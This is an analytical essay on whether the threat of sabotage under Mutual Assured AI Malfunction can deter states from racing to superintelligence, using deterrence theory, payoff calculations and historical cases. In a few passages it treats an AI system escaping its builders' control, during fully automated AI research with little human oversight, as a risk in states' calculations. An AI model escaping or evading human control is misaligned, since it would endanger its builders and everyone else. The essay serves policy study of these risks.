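# Can the Threat of Disruption Deter a State from Racing for Superintelligence?

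## What is the threat, and what is the disagreement?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on what a race to build such systems would mean for national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if a state came close to building superintelligence, rival great powers would sabotage its project. If every state expected sabotage, none would have much reason to race for dominance. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. It also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping a country's AI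 industry competitive, but MAIM is the part that started a debate among analysts of deterrence and AI policy.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a plain-language companion to the paper, argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it, and that either outcome endangers its rivals.

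If the builder keeps control, its sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers could let it develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, mention missile defences, advanced drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, though they put more weight on the pace of invention than on any single technology. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety.) The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, could no longer resist the state that holds it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this could amount to world domination.

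Promises would do little to calm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. One reason, according to Delaney in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that once a state gained a decisive advantage, the usual international pressures would no longer hold it to its earlier promises.

If the builder loses control of its system, the system threatens everyone, including the builder. The builder's good intentions would not protect anyone, so even its allies would have reason for alarm.

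Both dangers are greatest during what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. AI that assists human researchers does not count. In a recursion, the systems work at machine speed with very little human oversight, and each generation can hasten the arrival of the next. The lack of oversight makes loss of control more likely, and the speed could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

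Automating research can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two states are six months apart, which is roughly where Wildeford and Delaney put the United States and China from 2022 to 2025. While both work at the same ordinary pace, the leader is six months of research ahead, which the follower can tolerate. Then the leader automates its research and starts doing a decade's work in a year, one of the rates that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has floated. By the time the follower automates its own research six months later, the leader has done five years' worth of research at the old pace. At Altman's faster rate, a decade's work in a month, it has done sixty years' worth. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how much a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take would reduce the real one. But the gap widens this way as long as the speed-up is large and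 the follower cannot start its own immediately.

The size of the gap between leader and follower therefore matters more than the date on which either reaches a given capability. Delaney notes that there is no discrete threshold that would give a state supremacy for reaching it a week early. If the follower stays nearly level throughout, perhaps by stealing the leader's models, it has much less to fear.

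Some analysts do not expect a great leap. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone absolute hegemony. Mazarr works at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and helped to write its original critique of MAIM. Governments may act on the fear of a rival's hegemony whether or not it is sound. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Mazarr's RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever comes first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

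### What MAIM proposes

Under MAIM, great powers such as the United States and China each threaten to disable the other's bid for superintelligence, and each holds back its own projects partly because of the other's threat. Most writers simplify this by treating the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. The roles could be reversed, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions, so a threat against the US government restrains those companies only if the government is prepared to restrain them.

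The threatened response is disruption, which means any act by another state that delays or disables an AI project. The possible acts form an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks and finally broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Near the bottom, an intelligence service might quietly corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Higher up, missiles might hit a data centre or the power plant that supplies it. Starting with milder acts gives the target a chance to back down before the next rung and lets the attacker find out whether those acts are enough.

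Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry out such attacks today. Frontier AI data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, AI laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years.

A red line is the activity or threshold said to trigger a response, and the main one under MAIM is the intelligence recursion. Hendrycks has described it as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. An appendix to the paper lists other "critical capabilities", including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack. Critics doubt that an outside government could tell in time that a state had crossed any such line. Where the line falls also affects what a state must give up. In this debate, halting means abandoning the pursuit of superintelligence in response to a threat, and a state could do that and still use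 AI in its hospitals, businesses and armed forces.

The proposal includes measures to make mutual sabotage more stable, since poor intelligence might otherwise lead a state to strike too early or hit the wrong target. States would explain in advance which activities they regard as intolerable and how they would respond, and would keep talking as the technology changed. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would be less likely to grow into a wider war. They would also open their projects to some inspection; Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of AI hardware and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. The simplest version needs no treaty and relies on the capacities for spying and sabotage that states already have, while the more stable versions add verification and enforcement.

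States are also supposed to avoid hardening their AI projects too heavily, for instance by moving them into bunkers. A bunker protects a project from terrorists and saboteurs, but it prevents a rival from stopping the project by limited means. The rival may also see the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims that the early debate often conflated. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper predicted that states would behave this way or urged them to. Delaney later distinguished the two claims.

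Delaney's descriptive claim is a forecast with three steps. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China will take disruptive action because of that expectation. Third, the United States will back down in response rather than risk a world war. If all three steps hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own.

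The normative claim is that the safest path likely to be available is for the two powers to increase their AI capabilities slowly and together, each under the continuing threat of disruption. On this view, people who care about the outcome should help bring that about. A commenter defending the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article connected the claims by arguing that AI projects happen to be vulnerable now, because they need huge concentrations of computing power, and that states should work to keep them vulnerable even if later methods need less.

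A reader can accept the forecast and reject the recommendation. An American official who expected Chinese sabotage and wanted to defeat it would harden data centres, spread training across many sites and promise severe retaliation. An official who welcomed the restraint imposed by the threat of sabotage would put data centres in remote places and stop short of the strictest cybersecurity, so that China could see what was happening inside. Delaney lists both sets of policies. A reader can also like the idea of MAIM but doubt that governments will ever behave as it requires.

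### Deterring, punishing and compelling

Deterrence means dissuading another party from an action it might otherwise take. By the standard test, a threat succeeds if it makes the adversary expect less value from defying it than from complying (Schaub, 2009). A threat can do this in two ways.

Deterrence by denial lowers the expected benefit of defiance by making the action likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond that failure. A good lock deters a burglar by denial, and the threat of prison deters by punishment. Under MAIM, sabotage that ruins a training run is denial, because the racing state loses its project and whatever it has invested in it. An attack on the state's ports or navy would be punishment, because it would lose other things too. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis places the shift from denial to punishment near the top of the escalation ladder, where the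 broader hostilities begin.

Either kind of threat has to be credible: the target must believe that the threatening state can carry it out and would be willing to, given the consequences for itself. A threat meant to change behaviour also includes a promise to spare the target if it complies. As Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory*, kidnappers who kill the hostage leave the other side with no reason to concede. Similarly, a state that would sabotage its rival's programme whatever the rival did would give the rival no reason to comply.

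In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book on the uses of military force, the economist Thomas Schelling drew another distinction that bears on MAIM, between deterrence and what he named "compellence." Deterrence aims to keep an adversary from starting something, while compellence uses a threat to make an adversary do something. Later writers include making an adversary stop what it has already begun. The two differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat and can then wait, because the oncoming driver must decide whether to collide. Making the parked driver move is harder, because the oncoming driver has to go so fast that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also tends to require pressure that continues until the target gives way, and the state applying it has to be able to bear it for that long.

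MAIM involves both deterring a rival and compelling it to stop. A warning not to begin an intelligence recursion is deterrence as long as the rival has not begun one. Once the project is running, the same warning becomes a demand to stop, and the state that issued it must either act or drop the matter. Much of the escalation ladder applies to this second situation, because a state climbs it while the target continues its project.

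### Prevention where nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with nuclear deterrence that holds only in part. Under mutual assured destruction, each side has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Neither side can gain by striking first, so neither does. Retaliating would not repair the defender's ruined cities, so retaliation is valuable only as a threat.

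Disruption under MAIM comes before the rival has the capability that everyone fears, and if it works it removes the danger. A state might therefore want to carry it out even if the threat had failed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the contrast as one between retaliation and preemption, and liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. "Prevention" is more exact, because strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a strike against an imminent attack, whereas a state that sabotages a training run is trying to stop a rival from acquiring a capability.

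MAIM therefore does not have all the requirements of nuclear deterrence. It does not need an arsenal that can survive a first strike. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it does not need attribution either, since a government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whether or not it could prove who was responsible. "Mutual" means that each side can interfere with the other's AI projects, not that AI systems attack one another, as the name might suggest. Its advocates also ask less of it than the world has asked of nuclear deterrence, since they want it to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify better.

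Mazarr regards the difference in timing as a defect. In his view, the nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would institutionalize the first strike. Before his essay appeared, Hendrycks and Khoja had called the nuclear parallel a teaching aid and based the case for MAIM on features specific to AI.

### The dispute

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 13 March 2025) that even a credible threat might not deter a rival, because the rival would lose essentially the same thing, its programme, whether it halted or was attacked. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja answered that graduated threats are useful even against a state determined to race, since they raise its costs, slow it down and push it towards less dangerous methods. They also doubted that any state expecting such a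 response would go on racing regardless.

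## Why would a threat fail if stopping costs as much as being attacked?

Suppose a government wants superintelligence and believes a rival's threat to sabotage its programme unless it stops. If it stops, it will have no programme, which is also what happens if it carries on and the sabotage works. But if the sabotage fails, it gets superintelligence, so on these terms it has nothing to lose by carrying on.

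Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made this equal-cost argument in their RAND commentary. The same problem would arise with theft if the only penalty were having to return the goods, because a thief who sometimes got away with it would profit overall.

The critics also doubt that either country could hit enough of the other's AI facilities, or know when to do so. Their argument that stopping would be as bad as being attacked doesn't depend on those doubts, because there they assume the threat is credible. In the passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the critics write only that such a threat "might not deter" a rival. They don't say how often it would fail or against whom.

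### When racing beats halting

A simple calculation makes the argument exact. It uses five quantities:

- H is the value to the state of halting.
- W is the value of succeeding.
- M is the value of the outcome in which disruption ends the programme.
- q is the chance that disruption does end it.
- k is the extra cost of racing under threat, which the state pays whether or not it succeeds.

The extra cost k includes bunkers, spare data centres and the slower work that comes with tight security. It excludes whatever the state would spend on AI anyway. Chips and power stations are useful to businesses and hospitals as well as to a superintelligence project, so much of the spending on frontier AI does not count towards k.

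A state that goes by the average result will race if

(1 − q)W + qM − k > H

The equal-cost claim is that M = H. Putting H in place of M and subtracting H from both sides leaves

(1 − q)(W − H) > k

Here 1 − q is the chance of escaping disruption, and W − H is how much better success is than halting. If racing under threat brings no extra loss, k is zero, and the condition favours racing whenever the state prefers success to halting and has any chance of escaping disruption (q below 100%).

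Suppose W is 100, and H and M are both 0. If disruption has a 90% chance of stopping the programme, racing is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average and halting is worth 0, so the threat deters only if k is more than 10. The numbers in this section are illustrative, and only their proportions matter. Nobody knows how much a government would value superintelligence.

The state in the example races despite a nine in ten chance of failure because failing would leave it no worse off than halting. Most investors would avoid a project with those odds because they would lose their money if it failed.

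### How reliable must sabotage be?

A threat of pure denial therefore has to be nearly certain to work or make racing itself expensive. The more expensive racing is, the less reliable the sabotage needs to be. In the example, the threat deters if q is above 95% when k is 5, but q has to be above 99% when k is 1.

Mueller later made much the same point about the opposite problem, how to deter attacks on AI projects. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he notes that good defences will not deter an attacker who has little to lose by trying, since even a tiny chance of success makes the attack worthwhile. The same applies to a state that has little to lose by racing.

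Repeated sabotage could make stopping the programme nearly certain, even if any single attempt might fail. If each attempt had a 60% chance of stopping the programme, and the attempts were independent, three would stop it about 94% of the time. Racing would then be worth about 6. In practice the attempts would probably not be independent, since a defence that defeats one attack may well defeat the next. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the viability of repeated sabotage among its open research questions.

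The threatened state can also try to lower q. Mazarr has since argued that a state able to reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike, which gives it a reason to hurry. In the example, cutting q from 90% to 80% doubles the value of racing from 10 to 20, so the state would gain by spending up to 10 on the speed, secrecy or bunkers that achieved this. A threat that fails to deter may therefore still encourage the hidden, hardened race that MAIM's advocates most want to avoid.

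### Delay, and the size of the prize

In MIRI's essay, published a month after the RAND commentary, Abecassis reached a similar conclusion by asking whether the threat outweighs what the state hopes to gain. He thinks sabotage would mostly slow a project down. Developers who find a corrupted training run can restart from the last sound version of the model. Wildeford and Delaney likewise point out that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

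If they are right, the equal-cost argument understates the problem, because a state that suffers a delay can still win the prize, while a state that halts gives it up. Suppose the programme is worth 30 after disruption instead of 0. At q = 90%, racing is worth 10 + 27 = 37, so k would have to exceed 37 to deter the state.

However, the figure of 30 depends heavily on what the rival does in the meantime. A six-month delay could erase a six-month lead but would matter little to a state that was two years ahead.

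Abecassis argues that this penalty is weak compared with the enormous stakes. A state that fears domination has a reason to sabotage its rival's project, but the same fear is a reason to continue its own. He thinks the prospect of a delay is unlikely to stop a highly motivated state that believes its survival is at risk.

Suppose the state expects its rival to dominate it whether it halts or loses its programme, so that H and M are both −100. The difference between winning and halting is now 200, so at q = 90% the threat deters only if k exceeds 20, twice the earlier figure. To deter a state with more at stake, a threat must carry a larger penalty (k) or be more likely to succeed (q).

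Some US evidence suggests that governments may see the prize as large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. But slogans and recommendations are weak evidence of what a government would risk under threat. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, W − H may be fairly small for China, and modest costs might be enough to restrain it. The equal-cost argument applies most strongly to a state that is already determined to race.

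Although fear of a rival's superintelligence makes racing more attractive, fear of losing control of one's own makes it less so. Suppose a government thought that completing its programme carried a one-in-five chance of losing control of the system, and valued that outcome at −300. Completing the programme would then be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, and racing at q = 90% would be worth only 2. A small extra cost would then deter the government from racing.

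### What punishment adds

The rival could also threaten punishment. Call it P, and suppose that the state suffers it whenever disruption succeeds. With H and M at 0, racing is worth

(1 − q)W − qP − k

At q = 90%, a punishment of 12 deters the state even when k is zero, because the expected punishment (0.9 × 12 = 10.8) is more than the expected gain of 10. The table gives the break-even punishment, above which the state is deterred, at other levels of q, with W still at 100 and no extra cost of racing.

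| Chance that disruption stops the programme | Value of racing with no punishment | Break-even punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 5 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 |

The required punishment grows quickly as sabotage becomes less reliable. If disruption works only half the time, the punishment must be as large as the benefit of success. This is partly because, in this formula, a state that escapes disruption also escapes punishment. A smaller punishment would be enough if it followed every attempt to race, including successful ones. But a threat to punish a successful state is hard to believe if, as Mazarr expects, a state that has reached superintelligence can block an attack.

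Hardening can therefore make an otherwise sufficient punishment fail to deter. A punishment of 12 deters at q = 90%. If bunkers reduced q to 80%, racing would be worth 20 − 9.6 = 10.4, and the state would race unless the bunkers cost more than 10.4.

Deterrence also depends on whether the state believes the rival would carry out the punishment. If it sees only a 50% chance of that, the break-even figure at q = 90% doubles to about 22. Mueller observes that nuclear threats largely avoid this problem because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. Threats of more limited punishment have to be more believable to deter.

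Threatening to damage a state's AI facilities may not be enough to deter it. Citing the RAND commentary, Mueller suggests that a state losing the AI race might be quite willing to sacrifice its own AI assets to destroy its opponent's more valuable ones. He is discussing how to deter sabotage, and he concludes that retaliation would have to do more than damage the saboteur's own AI sector. Under MAIM, the same country may be the saboteur at one time and the racing state at another. If it is ready to lose its AI programme, the punishment has to damage something else it values.

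Abecassis, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, notes that analysts often consider denial more stable than punishment and less likely to lead to escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way both to discourage destabilising projects and to prevent escalation. Abecassis argues that doing both is hard. Sabotage confined to AI is safer but probably too weak to deter, while attacks on other assets might be strong enough but could escalate into war.

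Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, regard deterrence as a promising strategy overall. But if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone, which they think would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller avoid this problem by not trying to slow the rival. Their strategy relies on making the American AI industry resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

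MAIM's advocates can answer that their escalation ladder already includes broader hostilities. In Wildeford and Delaney's reconstruction of the case for MAIM, the United States would accept limits on AI because the harms of war with China are so great. In that version P is large, and the equal-cost argument no longer applies in its simple form. The argument is strongest against the lower rungs of the ladder, where the threatened state stands to lose little besides its AI programme. The upper rungs could deter if the state believed its rival would climb to them.

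### Cautious states and desperate ones

So far the state has judged the gamble by its average result. Abecassis allows that a government might be more cautious and refuse to race if failure looked likely enough, even when racing had the better average result.

In the simplest version of the argument, M equals H and racing brings no other losses. Racing then never leaves the state worse off than halting, so even a very cautious state can accept the gamble. Caution matters only when the state has something more to lose by racing. Abecassis's examples, losing a massive investment and starting an escalation, are both losses of this kind.

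A state's caution about losses can then matter a good deal. Suppose the punishment is 6, q is 90% and k is zero. Racing is worth 10 − 5.4 = 4.6 on average, so a state that weighs gains and losses equally will race. A more cautious state might give each unit of loss twice the weight of a unit of gain. For that state, racing is worth 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so it stops. Doubling the weight of losses has the same effect as doubling the punishment.

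Delaney gives reasons to expect caution from the United States. The American public does not treat a decisive strategic advantage as a priority and would strongly want to avoid nuclear war. A future in which the United States and China both survived as important states could also satisfy most American objectives. But he adds that hawks might prevail by portraying a concession to China as weakness.

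Caution can also favour continuing the race. Because private companies develop much of the technology, a government can race by leaving them alone. Abecassis suggests officials may let the companies continue because they fear any intervention would spoil their country's chance of winning. Uncertainty that makes one government hesitate could lead another to assume the worst about its rival and take greater risks.

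Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 shows how a state can come to see compliance as no better than war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) recounts how the Roosevelt administration responded to Japan's occupation of southern Indochina with an embargo that cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed. The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. Japanese leaders could let the embargo ruin their economy, give up their empire on the Asian mainland, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fight the United States. They also believed that their prospects would worsen the longer they waited. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor two months after Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto warned against starting a war with so little chance of success.

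In terms of the inequality, Japan's leaders valued halting so little that even a poor chance of success looked worth taking. But the costs were not equal, since defeat proved far more destructive than withdrawal would have been. Record also gives weight to pride, and finds that the Japanese underestimated American resolve and hoped to exhaust it in a long island war, so they may have overestimated their odds. The case therefore does not isolate the effect of equal costs, but it does suggest that even a severe threat can fail when the demand attached to it is close to total.

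### What has to be true for the costs to be equal

The equal-cost argument, in the form that leaves out P, needs four assumptions:

1. Disruption costs the state only its programme. If an attack also damaged the computers that its businesses and armed forces use, or led to a wider conflict, that extra harm would count as punishment.

2. Halting is total. In the example with W at 100 and q at 90%, racing is worth 10. If the state could halt and still keep AI worth 15 to it, which an attack would have destroyed, halting would be the better choice.

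3. Halting brings nothing in return. A reward worth 11, perhaps shared technology, would make halting more attractive than racing without any threat of punishment. Mueller treats rewards and reassurance as part of the same calculation as threats, though he warns that a state can go back on a promise too.

4. The only choices are halting and racing. Hendrycks and Khoja base much of their reply on the options in between, such as racing more slowly or by safer methods.

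## Is stopping really as costly as being attacked?

The equal-cost argument assumes that M, the value of losing the programme to disruption, equals H, the value of halting. It relies on a general rule from Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that a threat can coerce only if complying is less bad for the target than the harm the other side can inflict. For an AI programme, how M compares with H depends mainly on how severe the disruption would be and on what the rival does once the state has halted.

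### What a state keeps by halting

A state that stops can still use its existing models, data centres and power stations, some of which a missile strike would destroy. It also keeps its researchers and chips, so it could resume if its rival cheated. And it avoids the war that an attack might start.

Milder disruption, such as a corrupted training run, might delay the state by only weeks or months, which puts M above H. A missile strike on its data centres would put M well below H. Treating M and H as equal therefore understates the problem for covert sabotage and overstates it for open attack.

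If the state could resume within a week, a rival has little reason to trust the halt. The rival may demand that the state dismantle its largest clusters of chips or ship them abroad. The more the rival demands, the less the state gains by halting. If it had to give up every AI data centre, it would lose about as much as it would from a strike on them, leaving aside the deaths and the risk of war.

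### What can make halting worse

The greatest danger in stopping is that the rival keeps going. A state that stops alone may face the domination it was racing to prevent, and keeping its data centres would do little to make up for that.

Analysts disagree about how bad that would be. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed state can use decoys, vary its routines and keep its systems off networks, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that halted alone might lose wealth and influence but would remain very hard to conquer. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, and then put it to better use than they do. But a government that feared a disarming strike might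 race or attack even if no such strike were possible.

Halting under threat can also humiliate a government. Schelling observed that giving in to a compellent threat looks more like submission than heeding a deterrent one. The Soviet Union could say it had never meant to invade Western Europe, but it could not claim it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. A government that has not yet begun an intelligence recursion can likewise decline to start one and call this a safety decision, but if it shuts down a running project after an ultimatum, everyone will know it gave in to the threat. Schelling thought that vague or private demands could be less embarrassing to meet. This gives states a reason to explain their red lines to each other privately, although a vague red line is also easier to cross by mistake.

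Companies and investors would lose money too. The value of an AI company depends partly on what investors expect its future models to earn, and a company that has borrowed to build data centres needs that income to repay its lenders. A halt could therefore bring down share prices and leave some debts unpaid. These losses lower H, but an attack would cause many of them too, which lowers M. The losses favour racing only to the extent that a halt causes more of them than an attack would. One real difference is that voters can blame a foreign attacker for the damage it does, but would blame their own government for a halt.

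### Halting alone and halting together

The last section used a single value for halting. Halting needs at least two values, because a state that halts alone ends up in a very different position from one that halts alongside its rival.

Suppose domination by the rival is worth −100 to the state, the AI it could keep after halting is worth 15, and an attack would destroy that AI. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

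| Case | What happens to the state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Halting alone | It keeps its AI, but the rival dominates it | H = −85 |
| Halting together under verification | It keeps its AI, and nobody dominates it | H = 15 |
| Disrupted while the rival races on | It loses its AI, and the rival dominates it | M = −100 |

Success is still worth 100, disruption still has a 90% chance of stopping the programme, and racing brings no extra loss. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, which is slightly better than halting alone and far worse than halting together. The threat therefore deters the state if others halt too, but not if it would be halting alone, even though the attack and its chance of success are the same in both cases.

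The example also shows that the threat can fail even when M is lower than H. Halting alone is better than disruption by 15, but the state gives up a one-in-ten chance of winning instead of being dominated. Those two outcomes differ by 200, so the gap between H and M would have to exceed 20 to make up for the lost chance. What a state keeps by halting therefore matters, but much less than what its rival does.

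A state will rarely be sure that its rival has stopped, but the more reliable disruption is, the less the two sides have to trust each other. Halting is worth −85 to the state if the rival races and 15 if the rival also halts. If disruption is 90% reliable, the state should halt if it sees more than a 5% chance that the rival will do the same. If disruption worked only half the time, racing would be worth 0, and the state would need to be more than 85% confident that the rival would halt too. Both thresholds assume that the rival will certainly race if this state does.

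A serious reply to the equal-cost argument is that threats under MAIM are supposed to be mutual, so a state that gives in should be halting together with its rival. But that holds only if each side can stop the other. If the United States could disable China's projects but China could not disable American ones, China would face a demand to halt alone.

### Why fear of losing control favours halting

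Mutual halting looks even better to a state that doubts it could control superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the risk of losing control to argue against racing, without estimating how likely that is. It starts from what advocates of racing already believe, that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its builder if it escaped control.

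They also think the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. Fast improvement would leave little time to develop control methods, and methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on the next. A race makes this worse by shifting money and researchers from control to capabilities.

All of this lowers W. The last section valued losing control at −300. If completing the programme carried a one-in-four chance of losing control, success would be worth 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0. Halting together is worth 15, so the state would prefer that to completing the programme even if nobody threatened to interfere.

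Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if it expects the other to race. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable outcomes, and both sides prefer restraint.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, their reasoning requires 2 for that state and 0 for the one that holds back, though their table has these two reversed. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual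 restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

Fear of losing control does not by itself stop a state from racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence below 10% would reverse their decision.

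The case is weakest on whether states could verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, because it would need enormous data centres, and that inspectors could check it without exposing much else. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and run throughout the economy. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would therefore also reveal military and industrial secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. That exception is hard to sustain when the companies that sell the most advanced commercial models also say they are trying to surpass human ability at most tasks, and can use the same data centre for both purposes.

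A state also has a domestic reason to stop. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad, so a successful American project might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. Legislators and voters have good reason to fear this, but a leader who expected to control the system might not.

Fears of either kind could lead a state to ban superintelligence, or AI that improves itself, without any foreign threat. An enforced ban that also bound the armed forces and intelligence agencies would be strong evidence that the state valued halting for its own reasons. A bill is much weaker evidence, since it shows only what its sponsors want. The state might abandon even an enacted ban if it learned that a rival was racing ahead, so the ban would be better evidence that the state would halt if its rivals did too than that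 it would halt alone. But a ban would make halting less humiliating, because the government could present its compliance with a foreign demand as a policy it had already chosen.

### Would a state that halted be spared?

Halting is better than being attacked only if it prevents the attack. According to Schelling, a target of deterrence sees growing evidence that it will be spared if it complies, because each day it stays back and nobody shoots. A target of compellence has no such record to rely on, so if it moves back a mile, it cannot know whether it will be told to move back another.

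The same passage in Schelling covers demands that take a long time to satisfy, such as ending an activity and never resuming it. For these demands, the side making the threat needs some lasting guarantee, a hostage, or the ability to renew the threat. Data centres that stay within reach of a rival's missiles could serve as the hostage under MAIM. Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival, but only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to prevent bad behaviour. Making the American AI industry that vulnerable would be difficult, because it is large, has many spare parts and belongs to several private companies.

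*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) models when states need assurances. Threats are useful in most disputes, since both sides usually prefer a range of settlements to war and a threat can secure a better one. In their model, assurances become necessary when war would otherwise follow, either because power is shifting or because the sides place too little value on compromises. A race for superintelligence could have both features. The leader may be about to become far stronger, and a state that thinks the winner takes everything will see little value in second place.

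Steps that make a threat more believable can also make it harder to believe the promise not to punish a target that complies. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this the assurance dilemma. By different counts, American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time. Pauly argues that this is partly because some targets believe the threat but defy it because they expect to suffer whatever they do. The usual explanation is only that targets doubted the threats or thought they could bear the pain.

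Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect this, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- The threatening state may have other demands. China and the United States also quarrel over Taiwan and trade, so a government that halted its AI programme might face the same threat over something else. Pauly's remedy is to tie each punishment to a single demand, so that meeting the demand removes the punishment.
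- Other states may have their own reasons to attack. An American halt that satisfied China might not satisfy Russia. The threatening state therefore has to show that it can restrain others who might spoil the deal.
- Complying may reveal secrets. A state that declared a hidden data centre would be giving its rival a target. If the rival first shows what it already knows, the declaration gives less away.

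If the state were certain to be attacked even after halting, H would equal M. If it instead expects a 50% chance of attack after a joint halt, the values in the table make halting worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 100 = −42.5, still much better than −80 for racing. This fits Pauly's view that an assurance can work without being perfectly credible.

The threatening state would often have little to gain from attacking a programme that had really stopped, and an attack would be expensive and might start a war. Its promise not to attack if the programme stops is least believable when it cannot tell whether the programme has stopped, or when it wants to keep its rival permanently behind.

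Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested how people judge such promises. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied whether respondents read that China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands or had since pressed Vietnam for more.

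Chinese strength made the threats more credible and the promises less so. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the promises more credible. Respondents were also more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the promises. The experiment measured ordinary Americans' opinions about islands, and a government deciding about its AI programme may respond very differently. But the finding on strength is a problem for MAIM, because the state best able to carry out the threat may be the one whose promises its rival trusts least. Libya's experience also gives states reason to distrust such promises. It gave up its nuclear programme after American assurances in 2003, and the United States intervened against its government in 2011.

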